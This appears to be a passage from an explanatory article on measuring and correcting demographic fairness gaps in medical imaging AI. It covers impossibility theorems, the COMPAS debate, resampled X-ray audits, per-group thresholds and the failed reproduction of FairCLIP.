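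$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The model would need a false alarm rate of 2.6 percent in group B, about a quarter of group A's, to give both groups the same PPV while still detecting 80 percent of group B's ill patients. If two groups have different illness rates but the same PPV, they must differ in their false alarm rate, their missed-diagnosis rate, or both. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never raises a false alarm.

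Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

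Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. A score is calibrated if, in every group, 30 percent of patients with a score of 30 percent are ill, and likewise for every other score. Two further conditions are that ill patients have the same average score in every group, and that healthy patients do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same illness rate or the score predicts perfectly, and it can nearly meet them only if one of these is nearly true.

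Unequal error rates aren't necessarily a fault that better training could fix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose patients differ. For example, if one group usually reaches hospital at an earlier stage of a disease, its X-rays will show fainter signs, and any reader will miss the disease more often. Those patients are still worse off, but the remedy may be to change access to care rather than the model.

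### Giving every group the same cases

Auditors can get some of the control that face recognition testers have by choosing which X-rays to include. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the NIH collection by sex, three age bands and seven findings, and takes 72 images with the finding and 72 without it for each combination, so every group has the same illness rate. However, rare cases limit what the audit can cover. The researchers dropped pneumonia because the collection had only five cases in men aged 80 or over, and merged that age band with the one below it.

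Glocker and colleagues instead resampled their test images so that racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same illness rates. Before resampling, the model misclassified 25 percent of Black patients' abnormal MIMIC X-rays as normal, compared with 19 percent for white patients. After resampling, the rates were 21 and 20 percent, so most of that gap came from differences in age and illness rates. For pleural effusion, the false alarm rates were 22 and 15 percent before resampling and 22 and 16 percent after, so the gap hardly changed.

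An auditor can test a multimodal language model on identical images for every demographic group. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. The researchers found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy with a basic prompt and none when they asked the models to reason step by step. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two prompts.

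The researchers say that the errors fell disproportionately on Black patients, who accounted for four of the ten significantly low results among four racial groups. This is weak evidence, because if the ten results had been spread at random across the four groups, any particular group would have had four or more about 22 percent of the time.

Some differences may come from the text alone. *Hearsay* found that models offer diagnoses even when the image is missing, and that these diagnoses vary with the patient's described demographics. This could happen in a hospital if software passed on the patient's details but failed to retrieve the scan. An auditor should therefore repeat the test without images, because any gap that remains must come from the text.

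### Should each group have its own threshold?

Using a separate threshold for each group is misleading in a face recognition audit because the deployed system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. A hospital could, since it knows each patient's age and sex and often their race. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, because the racial gaps they found were in error rates and not in ranking. They did not test whether separate thresholds would work.

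The MIMIC results for pleural effusion suggest that if a hospital lowered the threshold for Black patients until their error rates matched those of white patients, the model would find about 8 more effusions and raise about 58 more false alarms per 1,000 X-rays of Black patients. The change is worthwhile if missing an effusion is worse than about seven false alarms. But a hospital that believes this should also consider whether its threshold for white patients is too high.

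The change would also widen the gap in predictive value. At the shared threshold, about 59 percent of flagged white patients and 52 percent of flagged Black patients had an effusion. With equal error rates, the figure for Black patients would fall to about 44 percent.

The main objection to separate thresholds is that they can treat two patients with the same risk differently. In the diabetes example, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* considers separate thresholds that give every racial group the same screening rate. Many Asian patients would then miss a screening that would probably benefit them. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) accepts separate thresholds when the groups have different interests at stake. It objects that equalising false positive rates requires separate thresholds even when the groups' interests are the same.

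This objection assumes that equal scores mean equal risk. If a model underestimates one group's risk, a shared threshold leaves some patients in that group untreated even though they are as ill as treated patients in other groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes this danger. Lowering the threshold for that group or recalibrating the scores would correct the error. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) disputes that calibration always determines whether a model is fair. It defines fairness by the average harm that decisions do to each group, and in some cases equal error rates achieve fairness in this sense without calibration.

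A hospital should check calibration first, because that shows whether a shared threshold already treats patients with the same risk alike. The error rates in the MIMIC table don't show this, because effusions were less common among Black patients. Even an accurate risk score would give these patients lower scores on average, so at a shared threshold the model would miss a larger share of their effusions and raise fewer false alarms.

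Setting thresholds by race also has practical problems. The hospital would have to decide which threshold applies to patients of mixed or unrecorded race, and a threshold for a small group would be based on few patients. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite research in which models made fair on one hospital's data were not consistently fair on new data. They cite a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Where this works, it is the better remedy because no patient's result depends on their race.

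### Gaps that change when the model is retrained

Developers can also try to remove a gap through training. In *FairCLIP*, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on 7,000 eye scans and their clinical notes, taken from a collection of 10,000 that also includes demographic details. Their method adds a penalty to CLIP's usual training objective when the distribution of similarity scores between scans and notes differs between one group and the whole population. To diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, the model compares a scan with the captions "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". The researchers reported that FairCLIP was fairer and more accurate than CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning.

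Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not reproduce that improvement. They trained each model three times, and the table gives the mean ± standard deviation across runs, in percent. The parity gap is the difference between racial groups in the share of patients the model classifies as having glaucoma.

| Model | Parity gap by race | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
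| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 8.75 ± 5.72 | 70.14 ± 1.63 |
| FairCLIP, original code | 11.77 ± 6.82 | 66.34 ± 1.60 |
| FairCLIP, corrected code | 12.63 ± 11.03 | 59.54 ± 4.79 |

Bakker and colleagues wrote the corrected version because the original code did not match the published description. The original code also picked the best model using the test set, which tends to overstate performance because a model can score well on one set of patients by luck.

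As Luo and colleagues intended, the penalty reduced the distance between Black patients' scores and those of all patients, from about 12,000 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 31. But the gap in diagnoses didn't shrink. One possible reason is that the penalty evens out how well scans match their own notes, while a diagnosis depends on how well a scan matches the two glaucoma captions.

The table doesn't show that FairCLIP made the gap worse, either. The two averages differ by 3 points, but with only three runs of each method, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. If the variation between these runs is typical, reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take around 70 runs of each method.

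A single run can therefore be very misleading about a training method. With ordinary fine-tuning, a gap of 3 points in one run and 14 in another would not be unusual. A researcher who compared a bad run of CLIP with a good run of FairCLIP would report that FairCLIP had removed most of the bias. Every run used the same test patients, so this variation is in addition to the sampling error within one test. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews similar findings that changing only the random seed had a large effect on measures of fairness in language models.

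The problem is less severe in some settings. When Bakker and colleagues trained the models to recognise gender in FairFace photographs, the parity gap by race was 22.71 ± 0.49 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.39 ± 0.87 with FairCLIP. The results varied little between runs, and FairCLIP made almost no difference to the gap.

A hospital auditing the model it has installed needs to test only that one training run, because that is the model used on its patients, not an average of several runs. The result stops applying once the developer retrains the model, even with the same data and settings, so the hospital needs a new audit after each update. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap should test it again on new patients, since part of its advantage is probably luck.
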